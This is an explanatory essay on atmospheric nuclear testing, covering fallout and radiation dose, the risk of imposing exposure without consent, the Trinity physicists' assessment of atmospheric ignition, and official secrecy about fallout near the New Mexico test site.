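# Nuclear tests, radiation experiments and the judgement of risks imposed without consent

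## Background: nuclear tests, radiation dose and consent to risk

Between 1945 and 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China exploded about 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The explosions scattered radioactive material over nearby towns and Pacific islands and, in small amounts, over the rest of the world. Armies stationed soldiers close to some of the blasts. In the same decades American government agencies paid for experiments in which doctors exposed patients to radiation or gave them radioactive substances. Before the first test, in July 1945, a few physicists who built the bomb had worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Most of the people at risk had no say in any of this, and many did not know about it. Governments later opened some of the records, held inquiries, fought lawsuits, paid compensation and in a few cases apologised,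 so historians can now follow these decisions in unusual detail.

### How a nuclear explosion makes fallout

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. A fusion bomb (also called a thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb) uses a fission explosion to force heavy forms of hydrogen to combine, which can release far more energy. A bomb's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). The two bombs the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 had a combined yield of about 36 kilotons. Bravo, a thermonuclear device the United States set off at Bikini Atoll in 1954, had a yield of 15 megatons, about 400 times as much. These yields come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), a review by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of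 Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR).

Fallout is radioactive material from a nuclear explosion that comes down to earth, near the site within hours or across the world over years. *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks* (Simon, Bouville and Land, 2006) lists three components: fragments of split atoms, other material made radioactive by absorbing neutrons, and bomb fuel that never split. Because the fragments do most of the harm, a bomb's total yield is a poor guide to how harmful its fallout will be. The largest bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton Soviet device tested in 1961, drew 97 percent of its energy from fusion and left only as much fission debris as a 1.5-megaton fission bomb. Bravo had less than a third of the Soviet bomb's yield but left about six times as much fission debris.

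The height of the explosion also affects how far the fallout travels. A fireball that touches the ground vaporises what it touches and sucks up soil as it rises. Much of the radioactive material then attaches to heavy particles that soon drop out of the cloud. For a burst on the surface, UNSCEAR assumes that half of the more volatile substances, which include the most important ones for health, come down locally or within a few thousand kilometres. If the fireball stays off the ground, nearly everything travels further. UNSCEAR sets the dividing line at a height of 55 × Y^0.4 metres, where Y is the yield in kilotons. This is about 140 metres for a 10-kiloton bomb and 870 metres for a one-megaton bomb.

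How long the debris stays up then depends on the yield. A 100-kiloton airburst near the equator leaves about 97 percent of its debris in the lower atmosphere, where rain soon washes it out. A 10-megaton airburst puts all of it into the stratosphere. Debris stays in the lower stratosphere for an average of three months to two years, and by the time it comes down it has spread around the globe. UNSCEAR estimates that tests with a total fission yield of 189 megatons deposited about 29 megatons' worth of debris locally and regionally and 160 megatons' worth worldwide. However, Simon, Bouville and Land point out that rainfall can concentrate fallout in patches far from the test site.

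Of the many radioactive substances in fallout, iodine-131, strontium-90 and caesium-137 come up often. Iodine-131 has a half-life (the time in which half of it decays) of eight days, which is long enough for it to land on pasture, pass through a cow and reach a child's milk. The thyroid gland needs iodine and absorbs the radioactive kind as it does the ordinary kind, so iodine-131 collects there. Children receive higher thyroid doses than adults because their glands are smaller and they tend to drink more milk. Researchers who reconstructed thyroid doses for 3,545 people near the Nevada test site found that the five with the highest doses had all drunk milk from a family goat.

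Strontium-90 and caesium-137 have half-lives of about 30 years, so they survive a slow return from the stratosphere. Iodine-131 mostly does not. In UNSCEAR's model, less than 5 percent of the iodine-131 that reached the ground came by way of the stratosphere, compared with about 90 percent of the strontium-90. Iodine was therefore mainly a danger to people downwind of a test, while strontium and caesium reached nearly everyone. Strontium behaves like calcium, so the body stores it in bone, next to the marrow that makes blood cells. Caesium spreads through the body, which loses half of it in roughly 100 days, but it lingers in soil and gives off penetrating gamma rays.

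### Who tested, and who lived nearby

People who lived where fallout from a test site came down are known as downwinders. Their number depends on who is included, and the available counts use different criteria for each site, so the last column of the table below shows only their rough scale and can't be used to rank the sites. The years come from Johnston's Archive's *Chronological Listing of Above Ground Nuclear Detonations*, a private compilation, and the other figures from UNSCEAR.

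| State | Years | Atmospheric tests | Main sites | People living nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945–1962 | 197, with the two bombs dropped on Japan | Nevada (86); Enewetak (42) and Bikini (23), Marshall Islands; Christmas Island (24); Johnston Island (12) | About 180,000 within 300 km of the Nevada site; about 250 islanders under Bravo's fallout |
| Soviet Union | 1949–1962 | 219 | Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan (116); Novaya Zemlya, Arctic (91) | About 10,000 in settlements bordering Semipalatinsk; 1.7 million in the wider region in 1960 |
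| United Kingdom | 1952–1958 | 21 | Monte Bello, Emu and Maralinga, Australia (12); Malden and Christmas Islands (9) | No local count |
| France | 1960–1974 | 45 | Algerian Sahara (4); Mururoa and Fangataufa, Polynesia (41) | About 5,000 within 1,000 km of the Polynesian sites; 184,000 on Tahiti, 1,200 km away; no count for Algeria |
| China | 1964–1980 | 22 | Lop Nor | About 400,000 in towns 400 to 800 km downwind |

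The rows add up to 504. UNSCEAR's total is 543 because it includes 39 safety tests, which were experiments with conventional explosives that produced no nuclear yield but scattered plutonium in several places. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives 528, mainly because it leaves out the two bombs dropped on Japan and the British safety tests. Johnston's Archive lists a possible explosion in 1979 under South Africa, but the Arms Control Association leaves it out because no government has officially determined that it was a nuclear test. The association does cite strong evidence from independent experts that Israel carried out a test with South African help.

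After the 1963 treaty against atmospheric testing, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom moved their tests underground. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested only underground. Underground tests release far less radioactive material than atmospheric ones, but 32 of those in Nevada vented enough to contaminate land outside the site.

The most recent nuclear explosion in the Arms Control Association's tally is North Korea's test of September 2017. In October 2025, President Trump seemed to call for the United States to resume explosive testing when he told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that some people took this to mean explosions and others missiles. As of early October 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive testing. Trevithick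 (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, described an underground blast in Nevada that used conventional explosives and was meant to improve the detection of other countries' secret tests.

### Measuring dose

Scientists measure the radioactivity of a field or a glass of milk in becquerels, where one becquerel is one atomic decay per second. Health effects depend on the dose. Absorbed dose is the radiation energy taken up per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. American records from the testing years use the rad, and 100 rad make one gray.

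The harm from radiation depends on its type and the organs exposed, as well as the energy absorbed. A joule from the alpha particles that plutonium emits does about twenty times the damage of a joule from gamma rays, and some organs are more prone to cancer than others. Effective dose adjusts for both and is measured in sieverts (the older unit, the rem, is a hundredth of a sievert). When gamma rays reach the whole body evenly, an absorbed dose of one gray gives an effective dose of one sievert, so many documents treat the two units as interchangeable. But a child whose thyroid absorbs one gray from iodine-131 has an effective dose of only about 40 millisieverts, because the rest of the body gets almost nothing. A reader who sees only the effective dose will underestimate the harm to the thyroid.

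Simon, Bouville and Land give doses of about 0.02 milligray from cosmic rays on a transatlantic flight, about 1 milligray a year from natural sources outside the body, and 15 to 20 milligrays from a whole-body CT scan. Worldwide fallout was small by comparison for any one person. UNSCEAR puts the world average in the peak year, 1963, at 0.11 millisievert. The 180,000 people around the Nevada site received an average of 2.8 millisieverts each from radiation outside the body over all the tests of the 1950s, but 45 of them received between 60 and 90. On Rongelap, the inhabited atoll that Bravo's fallout hit hardest, the whole-body dose before evacuation was about 2 grays, or 2,000 milligrays.

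### Radiation sickness, cancer and the linear no-threshold model

A dose like Rongelap's kills so many cells that vomiting can begin within hours, and hair loss, infection and bleeding may follow over the next weeks as the bone marrow fails. Doctors rarely see this radiation sickness when the whole body has received much less than 1 gray. The illness has a threshold dose, above which it becomes more severe as the dose rises. At around 4 grays, about half of those exposed die if they get no medical care.

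Radiation can damage a cell's DNA without killing the cell, and the damage may contribute to cancer years later. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe, and no one can tell from the tumour what caused it. According to Simon, Bouville and Land, leukaemia and thyroid cancer appear within about a decade of exposure and other solid tumours later. People first feared that fallout would cause genetic defects in the children of those exposed, but decades of follow-up of bomb survivors and X-ray patients have not found such an effect.

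Most of what scientists know about cancers caused by radiation comes from survivors who were within three kilometres of the explosions at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received large doses. Most downwinders received far less. Below about 100 millisieverts, any extra cancers are usually too few to detect among the many that occur anyway, so the risk has to be estimated from the effects of higher doses. The usual method is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Under this model, one millisievert adds a thousandth of the cancer risk that one sievert adds.

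Under the model, expected cancers depend only on the collective dose, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people. The people around the Nevada site had a collective dose of about 500 person-sieverts (180,000 times 2.8 millisieverts). Five hundred million people who each received a thousandth of a millisievert would have the same collective dose. The model therefore predicts the same number of extra cancers in both groups, though nobody could ever identify the people whose cancers were caused by the radiation.

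Critics of the model think that cells repair small amounts of damage, so that low doses do less harm than the straight line implies, or none. The argument has recently become political in the United States. An executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to revisit its radiation rules, and faulted the model for lacking a "sound scientific basis". In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to drop its rule that exposures be "as low as reasonably achievable", which rests on the model, but to keep its dose limits. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the proposal still uses the model, and the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) adds that it does so more narrowly than before. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers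 and Communities at Risk* criticizes the proposal but welcomes the agency's confirmation of the science behind the model. The NRC kept the model despite orders to reconsider it, which suggests that the alternatives are no better established, though it does not prove that the straight line is right at very low doses.

### Consent and risk imposition

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Fallout is an example, since someone exposed to it can live with a raised chance of cancer for forty years and then die of something else. Imposing a risk cannot always be wrong, or it would be wrong to drive a car. Whether it is acceptable depends on how large the risk is, who benefits, whether there was a safer alternative, and whether the people exposed agreed to it.

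Informed consent is agreement freely given by a person who has been told the relevant risks and can refuse.

People may not be asked to accept a risk. Everyone alive in 1963 received some dose from the tests, and no government sought the agreement of the world's population or had any obvious means of doing so. People may be asked but not told, like a patient who agrees to a treatment without learning that it is an experiment. They may be misled, which is often worse than not being told. A mother who hears that the cloud overhead is harmless has no reason to keep her children indoors or throw away the milk. They may also be unable to refuse. A soldier under orders can know all about the risk and still have to stand where his officer puts him, and a prisoner or a very sick patient may agree because refusing does not seem like a real option.

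The same person can suffer several of these wrongs, but it is useful to distinguish them because they call for different remedies. An honest warning would have helped a dairy farmer in Utah far more than a soldier in a trench, for whom it would have done very little. That elected governments made these decisions on their citizens' behalf is not a sufficient defence, because Marshall Islanders had no vote in American elections and villagers in Soviet Kazakhstan had no free elections. The Arms Control Association notes that most test sites lie on the lands of indigenous peoples, far from the capitals of the states that tested.

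A legal precedent binds later courts because of the authority of the court that set it. A past moral judgement has no such authority, so these cases can guide a present decision only if it shares the features that made them right or wrong. Those features must be known and general enough to occur elsewhere, as when the agency running the tests also vouched for their safety. The fact that the danger came from iodine in milk is too specific. The records must also show what the people in charge knew and what they told others, because a judgement based on facts nobody had at the time cannot help someone who must decide without hindsight. A relevant difference, such as a war or a much smaller risk, can weaken or defeat the precedent. The absence of harm does not, because the physicists who decided in 1945 that the chance of setting the air over New Mexico on fire was small enough made that decision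 for everyone, even though the air did not catch fire.

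## How the Trinity physicists judged the risk of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, brought a small group of theoretical physicists to Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) gives the traditional account that they answered the question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. They hoped the heat of a fission bomb would start fusion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air.

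Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If enough of that energy went into fusing neighbouring nuclei, the reaction might spread from the fireball through the whole atmosphere. This is called atmospheric ignition, though it does not involve ordinary burning.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science journalist John Horgan, includes the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what happened next. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile Bethe worked out how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react. Each has seven protons, so at a given distance they repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei do. He concluded that a reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, Bethe said, and so did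 Oppenheimer when he came back.

Compton remembered a less certain outcome. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) draws on his memoir *Atomic Quest*, in which he and Oppenheimer talked at his holiday home on a Michigan lake and concluded that only further experiments could rule out a runaway reaction. By the time of the first test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Philip Ball's article in the magazine *Nautilus* dates the visit to July 1943, but the Berkeley meeting that prompted it took place a year earlier.

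Work on the problem continued at Los Alamos, where Teller gave it to Konopinski. Bethe recalled that "one or two very good papers" settled the question. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but the version available today dates from after the test, so it is uncertain how closely its argument matches what the physicists had written before the test.

The physicists exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test, before dawn on 16 July 1945 in the New Mexico desert. Shortly before the explosion, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the device that started its chain reaction. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's overseers, saw the flash last much longer than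 he expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a classified Los Alamos report dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Popular accounts often place it before the test. In HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, Teller and Konopinski announce their findings six months before Trinity, suggesting that they had a finished proof before the test. Wiescher and Langanke say the government declassified the report in 1979, while Ball says 1973.

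### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy that the region would lose. If the loss is greater at every temperature, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Where they did not know a quantity, they assumed a value that would make ignition more likely.

The physicists worried most about a reaction in which two nitrogen-14 nuclei fuse to form magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy used for single particles), although other outcomes of the same collision yield less usable energy. They also needed the cross section, which expresses the chance that two nuclei will react as a target area, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They had no measurement of it, so they used the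 physical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, which amounts to assuming that every collision causes a fusion. They ran the calculation with 2 barns at all energies, then with lower values below 8.5 MeV, where the nuclei have too little energy to overcome their electrical repulsion and can fuse only by quantum tunnelling.

The energy gained by each nitrogen nucleus per second is then

½ × N × σ × v × Q

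where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per fusion. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Physicists often express very high temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. At a temperature of T MeV, v is about 5.9 × 10⁸ × √T centimetres per second, and the whole expression comes to 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond. This agrees with the formula in LA-602. At 10 MeV, each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

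Alpha particles and other fusion products share their energy mainly with nuclei, which pass some of it on to the electrons around them. Fast electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and this energy is lost because air is so transparent to X-rays. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It is about a thousand at 11 billion degrees, according to Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. It falls quickly as the temperature rises, to only about 1.6 near 10 MeV, which the three physicists called "disquieting". At that temperature the electrons would radiate about 2.1 MeV per microsecond, compared with a gain of 1.3. A cross section of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have made the gain equal to the loss.

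No bomb could have taken the air anywhere near that point. A temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, and Bethe (1946) estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the air or water around a bomb reaches roughly one million. The bomb would also have to heat a large volume at once, because the alpha particles would otherwise fly out of the hot region and take their energy with them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the necessary radius at 57 metres. The energy this requires can be checked with simple arithmetic:

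- A sphere with a radius of 57 metres holds about 776,000 cubic metres of air, which contain about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei.
- At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone need about 6 × 10³² MeV.
- The complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV.
- The bomb would therefore have to split about 1.2 million kilograms of material.

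The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*), and its yield of about 20 kilotons means that only about one kilogram split. Heating the sphere of air would take some 24,000 megatons, nearly 500 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. Even this figure is too low, because it leaves out the electrons. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also thought that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air in this way, so more than 100 million kilograms of material would have to split.

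They added that, in a large enough region of hot air, X-rays would collide with electrons before escaping and take still more energy from them. This would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

The physicists still did not claim to have proved that ignition was impossible in all circumstances. They allowed for a remote chance that the air might sustain some more complicated kind of burning. They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They ended by writing that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable". These reservations applied more to the much larger bombs that Teller wanted to build than to a bomb like Trinity, which released far less energy than ignition would have required.

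### The three-in-a-million threshold

The best-known number for this risk comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to Compton. She quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In a passage that Yiu reprints, she added that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who preferred slavery to running the risk should not accept a three-in-a-million chance either. Horgan's retelling gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

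It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated Compton's figure for the probability of a catastrophe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of that probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe through an intermediary where the figure came from. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

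Kent nevertheless thinks that Compton probably said it. As far as he knows, Compton never corrected Buck, although he had every reason to if she had wrongly portrayed him as gambling with humanity's future. Ball, in *Nautilus*, questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat almost word for word what Compton had published in *Atomic Quest* three years before. At most, the number shows how much risk Compton considered tolerable in retrospect in 1959, and it is poor evidence that anyone applied such a limit in 1942 or 1945.

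If Compton did hold to this limit, a risk just under it was equivalent, in expected deaths, to killing about 6,900 people, which is three millionths of the roughly 2.3 billion alive in 1945. A government at war might have thought that tolerable. But a count of expected deaths leaves out the people who would never be born if everyone died, and by that measure a small chance of extinction is no worse than the certain loss of a small town.

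Kent calculated that, to be consistent with the standards governments apply to ordinary radiation hazards, even someone who tolerates a lot of risk and places no value on future generations would have to keep the chance of global catastrophe to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Compton's figure is three billion times as large. Kent had a peacetime physics experiment in mind, and a race against Nazi Germany could justify more risk. But Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity, so the test could no longer save anyone from the slavery that Compton had weighed against the catastrophe.

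In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois, revived Buck's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might set off the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea, and he presented three in a million as the probability the physicists had found. Bethe replied in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Dudley accepted some of the criticism but suggested other ways a runaway reaction might start, including the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the ocean. The editor ended the exchange by noting that such fusion requires temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in a classified letter to the Department of Energy that even bombs of unrealistically high yield could not start a self-sustaining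 reaction in the air or the sea.

Bethe was right that physical laws either permit ignition or do not, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead still has to ask how likely it is that the physicists have made a mistake.

### Testing the theory at Oak Ridge

Bethe wrote his 1946 article in response to public concern about the coming nuclear tests at Bikini, one of which would be under water. He said that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but that it would be "absolutely essential" to examine the question again in detail before testing an improved bomb. Wiescher and Langanke write that the worry lasted throughout the American test programme, because bombs became up to a thousand times more powerful and underwater tests involved denser material with more hydrogen.

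In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other and how often oxygen nuclei do. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, later became the laboratory's director. He recalled that, for security reasons, nobody had directly told the experimenters why the data were of interest. They could do their work accurately without knowing, but they could not suggest a better measurement or point out a reaction that the theorists had missed.

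Their results showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 assumed. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately chosen a pessimistic figure, 2 barns. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a more general analysis and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear reaction under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium as real oceans contain.

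### Settled by calculation, or a gamble

Bethe always maintained that the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity, and much supports him. Even if the physicists had badly underestimated how readily nitrogen fuses, the bomb would have supplied at most a millionth of the energy needed to heat the 57-metre sphere. The electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion so hard to start, was also among the best understood parts of nuclear physics. The physicists' early mistakes had exaggerated the danger. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but later found that this was very difficult. Nitrogen is much harder to fuse than deuterium.

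Wiescher and Langanke argue that nobody could rule out ignition without measured cross sections. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a motive to exaggerate the contrast, but the admission is still notable because he had raised the worry himself.

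The same physicists badly misjudged another fusion reaction. In 1943 a team at Purdue University measured the cross section for deuterium and tritium (an even heavier form of hydrogen) and found it to be very large. One of the team recalled that Bethe "for a time" did not believe the result. Chadwick and colleagues describe better measurements, made at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, which showed that at the energies relevant to a weapon this reaction was a hundred times as likely as fusion between two deuterium nuclei. The cause was a resonance, an energy at which the nuclei combine unusually easily, which no one could have predicted without measurements. A similar surprise with nitrogen would have mattered less, because LA-602 already assumed that every collision caused a fusion. In his 1946 article, Bethe also allowed for the strongest possible resonance and still found a chain reaction out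 of reach by many powers of ten.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises the physicists for taking the danger seriously but doubts that they managed it adequately. Wartime secrecy prevented any outside review of the calculations. The scientists' own side also stood to gain from the bomb, which left them open to motivated thinking. Ord cites the 1954 Bravo test as evidence that they could make serious errors. Los Alamos scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons because they assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute nothing. It supplied more than half of the energy that came from the lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and knew more about fusion by then. Ord argues that we should demand less than a 1 percent chance of a major error in a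 calculation on which everyone's life depends, and he is not sure that the atmosphere calculation met that standard.

He argues that the chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that the calculation contains a serious error, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if there is such an error. If, for illustration, the chance of an error were 1 percent and an error would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition, the overall risk would be one in 100,000. That is more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, even though the calculated risk is zero.

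The second number is the weak point in applying this to Trinity. At Bravo, overlooking a single reaction was enough to triple the yield. To ignite the air, an overlooked reaction would have had to make up an energy shortfall of at least a factor of a million and then outpace the losses as it spread. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did overlook a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 omits the one in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14. That reaction took place in every atmospheric test, and the tests roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air by the 1960s, but it cannot sustain itself. The conclusion was therefore well founded, although the calculation was incomplete. Ord's criticism of the procedure still holds, because nobody outside the physicists' circle was in a position to notice any fatal mistake.

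That very small circle consisted of Compton, the physicists at Berkeley and some of the staff at Los Alamos. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding, and a separate group of atomic scientists to analyse the problem independently. Both were possible without breaking secrecy. After the war, outsiders could object. Before the Bikini tests, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe seemed very weak.

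In Germany a related question did reach the head of government, though in a confused form. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a fission reaction could run on without limit, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect. According to Ball, Germany gave up on the bomb because its scientists doubted they could build one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

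No one asked the rest of the world to consent to the risk, and officials told people near the site little about the test. Carr describes how the authorities evicted ranching families from the test site and hired construction workers without telling them what they were building. Officials had also prepared a press release attributing the flash to an exploding ammunition dump.

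## How secrecy and reassurance kept people near American test sites uninformed

Fallout from the Trinity test came down on New Mexico ranches where people lived. A month before the test, two Los Alamos scientists, Hirschfelder and Magee (1945), warned Kenneth Bainbridge, who was running it, in *Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud* that there was a "definite danger" of radioactive dust falling on nearby towns and forcing their evacuation.

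In May, Los Alamos had rehearsed the test by blowing up 108 tons of ordinary explosive with a little plutonium in it, and measured how much of the radioactivity ended up on dust grains of different sizes. Hirschfelder and Magee assumed that the dust from the real bomb would rise to 12,000 feet and drift on a 30-mile-an-hour wind. Grains 74 to 149 thousandths of a millimetre across, which carried about 18 percent of the radioactivity, would take from 35 minutes to 2 hours 22 minutes to fall, so they would land 17 to 71 miles away. Along a path three miles wide, each square mile would get about 0.11 percent of the bomb's total radioactivity.

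A person standing there T hours after the explosion would receive about 7/T roentgens an hour. (The roentgen is an old unit of exposure to gamma rays, and one roentgen gives the body roughly 10 milligrays.) The total from the first hour to the twenty-fourth is 7 × ln 24, or about 22 roentgens. That is too little to cause radiation sickness, but the official safety limit was 0.1 roentgen a day. Hirschfelder and Magee proposed laying crushed rock and concrete around the tower and coating the ground with oil out to 2,000 feet, so that the fireball would suck up less dirt. The coating would take 750,000 gallons of oil, "a large amount but not prohibitive".

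Three weeks later, Hirschfelder and Magee (1945) lowered the estimate in *Improbability of Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud*. They argued that much of the radioactive material would stick to a fine smoke of vaporised sand and stay aloft unless a thunderstorm washed it down. They thought this would cut the fallout on a town by a factor of 2 to 10, leaving between 2 and 11 roentgens on the first day. They gave a physical argument and admitted that they could not put a firm number on it, so there is no need to suppose that anyone pressured them. Hirschfelder later complained, though, that "very few people believed us".

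### The ammunition dump

General Leslie Groves, who commanded the bomb project, did not want to hear about fallout. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, reports that when James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, brought him the safety plan, Groves asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper chain known for sensational stories. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract the press, and he approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, persuaded him. Fear of lawsuits also helped persuade him. Louis Hempelmann, who directed health at Los Alamos, wrote that his group needed "records which may have medico-legal bearing".

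Hempelmann also wrote that no person should "of his own will" receive more than 5 roentgens at one exposure. Oppenheimer approved evacuating people living nearby only if their total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for a single exposure and the second for an accumulated total, but the limit was much looser for the people who had not chosen the risk.

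On the morning of the Trinity test, the Army announced that an ammunition magazine had exploded. Trinity Remembered's *Official Statement* reproduces the text, in which the commander of the Alamogordo air base added that "gas shells" in the magazine might make it desirable "to evacuate temporarily a few civilians from their homes". About 140 soldiers were waiting with trucks, tents and food for 450 people. If they had evacuated anyone, they would have given a false reason. Families who believed they had escaped a gas leak would have had no reason, when they went home the next day, to avoid drinking the rainwater in their tanks, which fallout could have contaminated.

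Two days after the Trinity test, Groves told the Secretary of War that the Office of Censorship had helped limit newspapers to the approved release and brief eyewitness stories (Groves 1945, *The Blind Saw the Light*). According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Trinity*, the government did not disclose the real cause of the explosion until after the bombing of Hiroshima. Business Insider reports that the *El Paso Herald-Post* admitted on 31 August that the Army had duped it.

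The readings on the day were alarming. Arthur Breslow, one of the monitors, drove into a valley full of radioactive dust without his respirator and breathed through a slice of bread. He heard by radio that an evacuation might be imminent, but the readings then fell and the soldiers stood down in the early afternoon. A few days later Warren reported to Groves that no house his monitors had checked had received a dangerous amount. He added that the dust had been "potentially a very dangerous hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and recommended that any future test site have no population within at least 150 miles. He was blunter in a private letter to Nolan on 22 July, writing "Boy what a narrow escape" and adding that with the steady wind they had originally planned on there would have been "a high mortality".

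Warren's assurance covered only the houses his monitors had visited. Army surveyors had missed the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson near a canyon where total exposure reached 230 roentgens. Hempelmann calculated that they had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the allowable limit was 1.4. Rain on the night after the test had probably washed fallout into their drinking water. Hempelmann and his colleagues visited several times, took water samples and noted that the family seemed in excellent health, but apparently never told them of any risk.

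Wartime secrecy can't explain this, because Hempelmann was still visiting the Ratliffs in November 1945, three months after the bomb became public knowledge. Years later he said that a few people had probably been overexposed but that neither they nor the scientists could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it".

### Choosing a site in Nevada

The next American tests took place in the Pacific, but weapons designers disliked the distance and expense. Reines (1947), in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, examined for Los Alamos whether they could test safely in the continental United States. He thought that 20 miles would protect people from the blast, heat and direct radiation of even a 100-kiloton bomb, but fallout does not decrease predictably with distance. He called the results at Trinity, where nobody had tried to keep the dust down, "a cause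 for alarm". Rough measurements 120 miles away implied a two-week dose of 5 to 10 roentgens. Reines liked the Trinity site for future tests but wrote that scientists would need further studies before they could give "any reliable answer" on safety.

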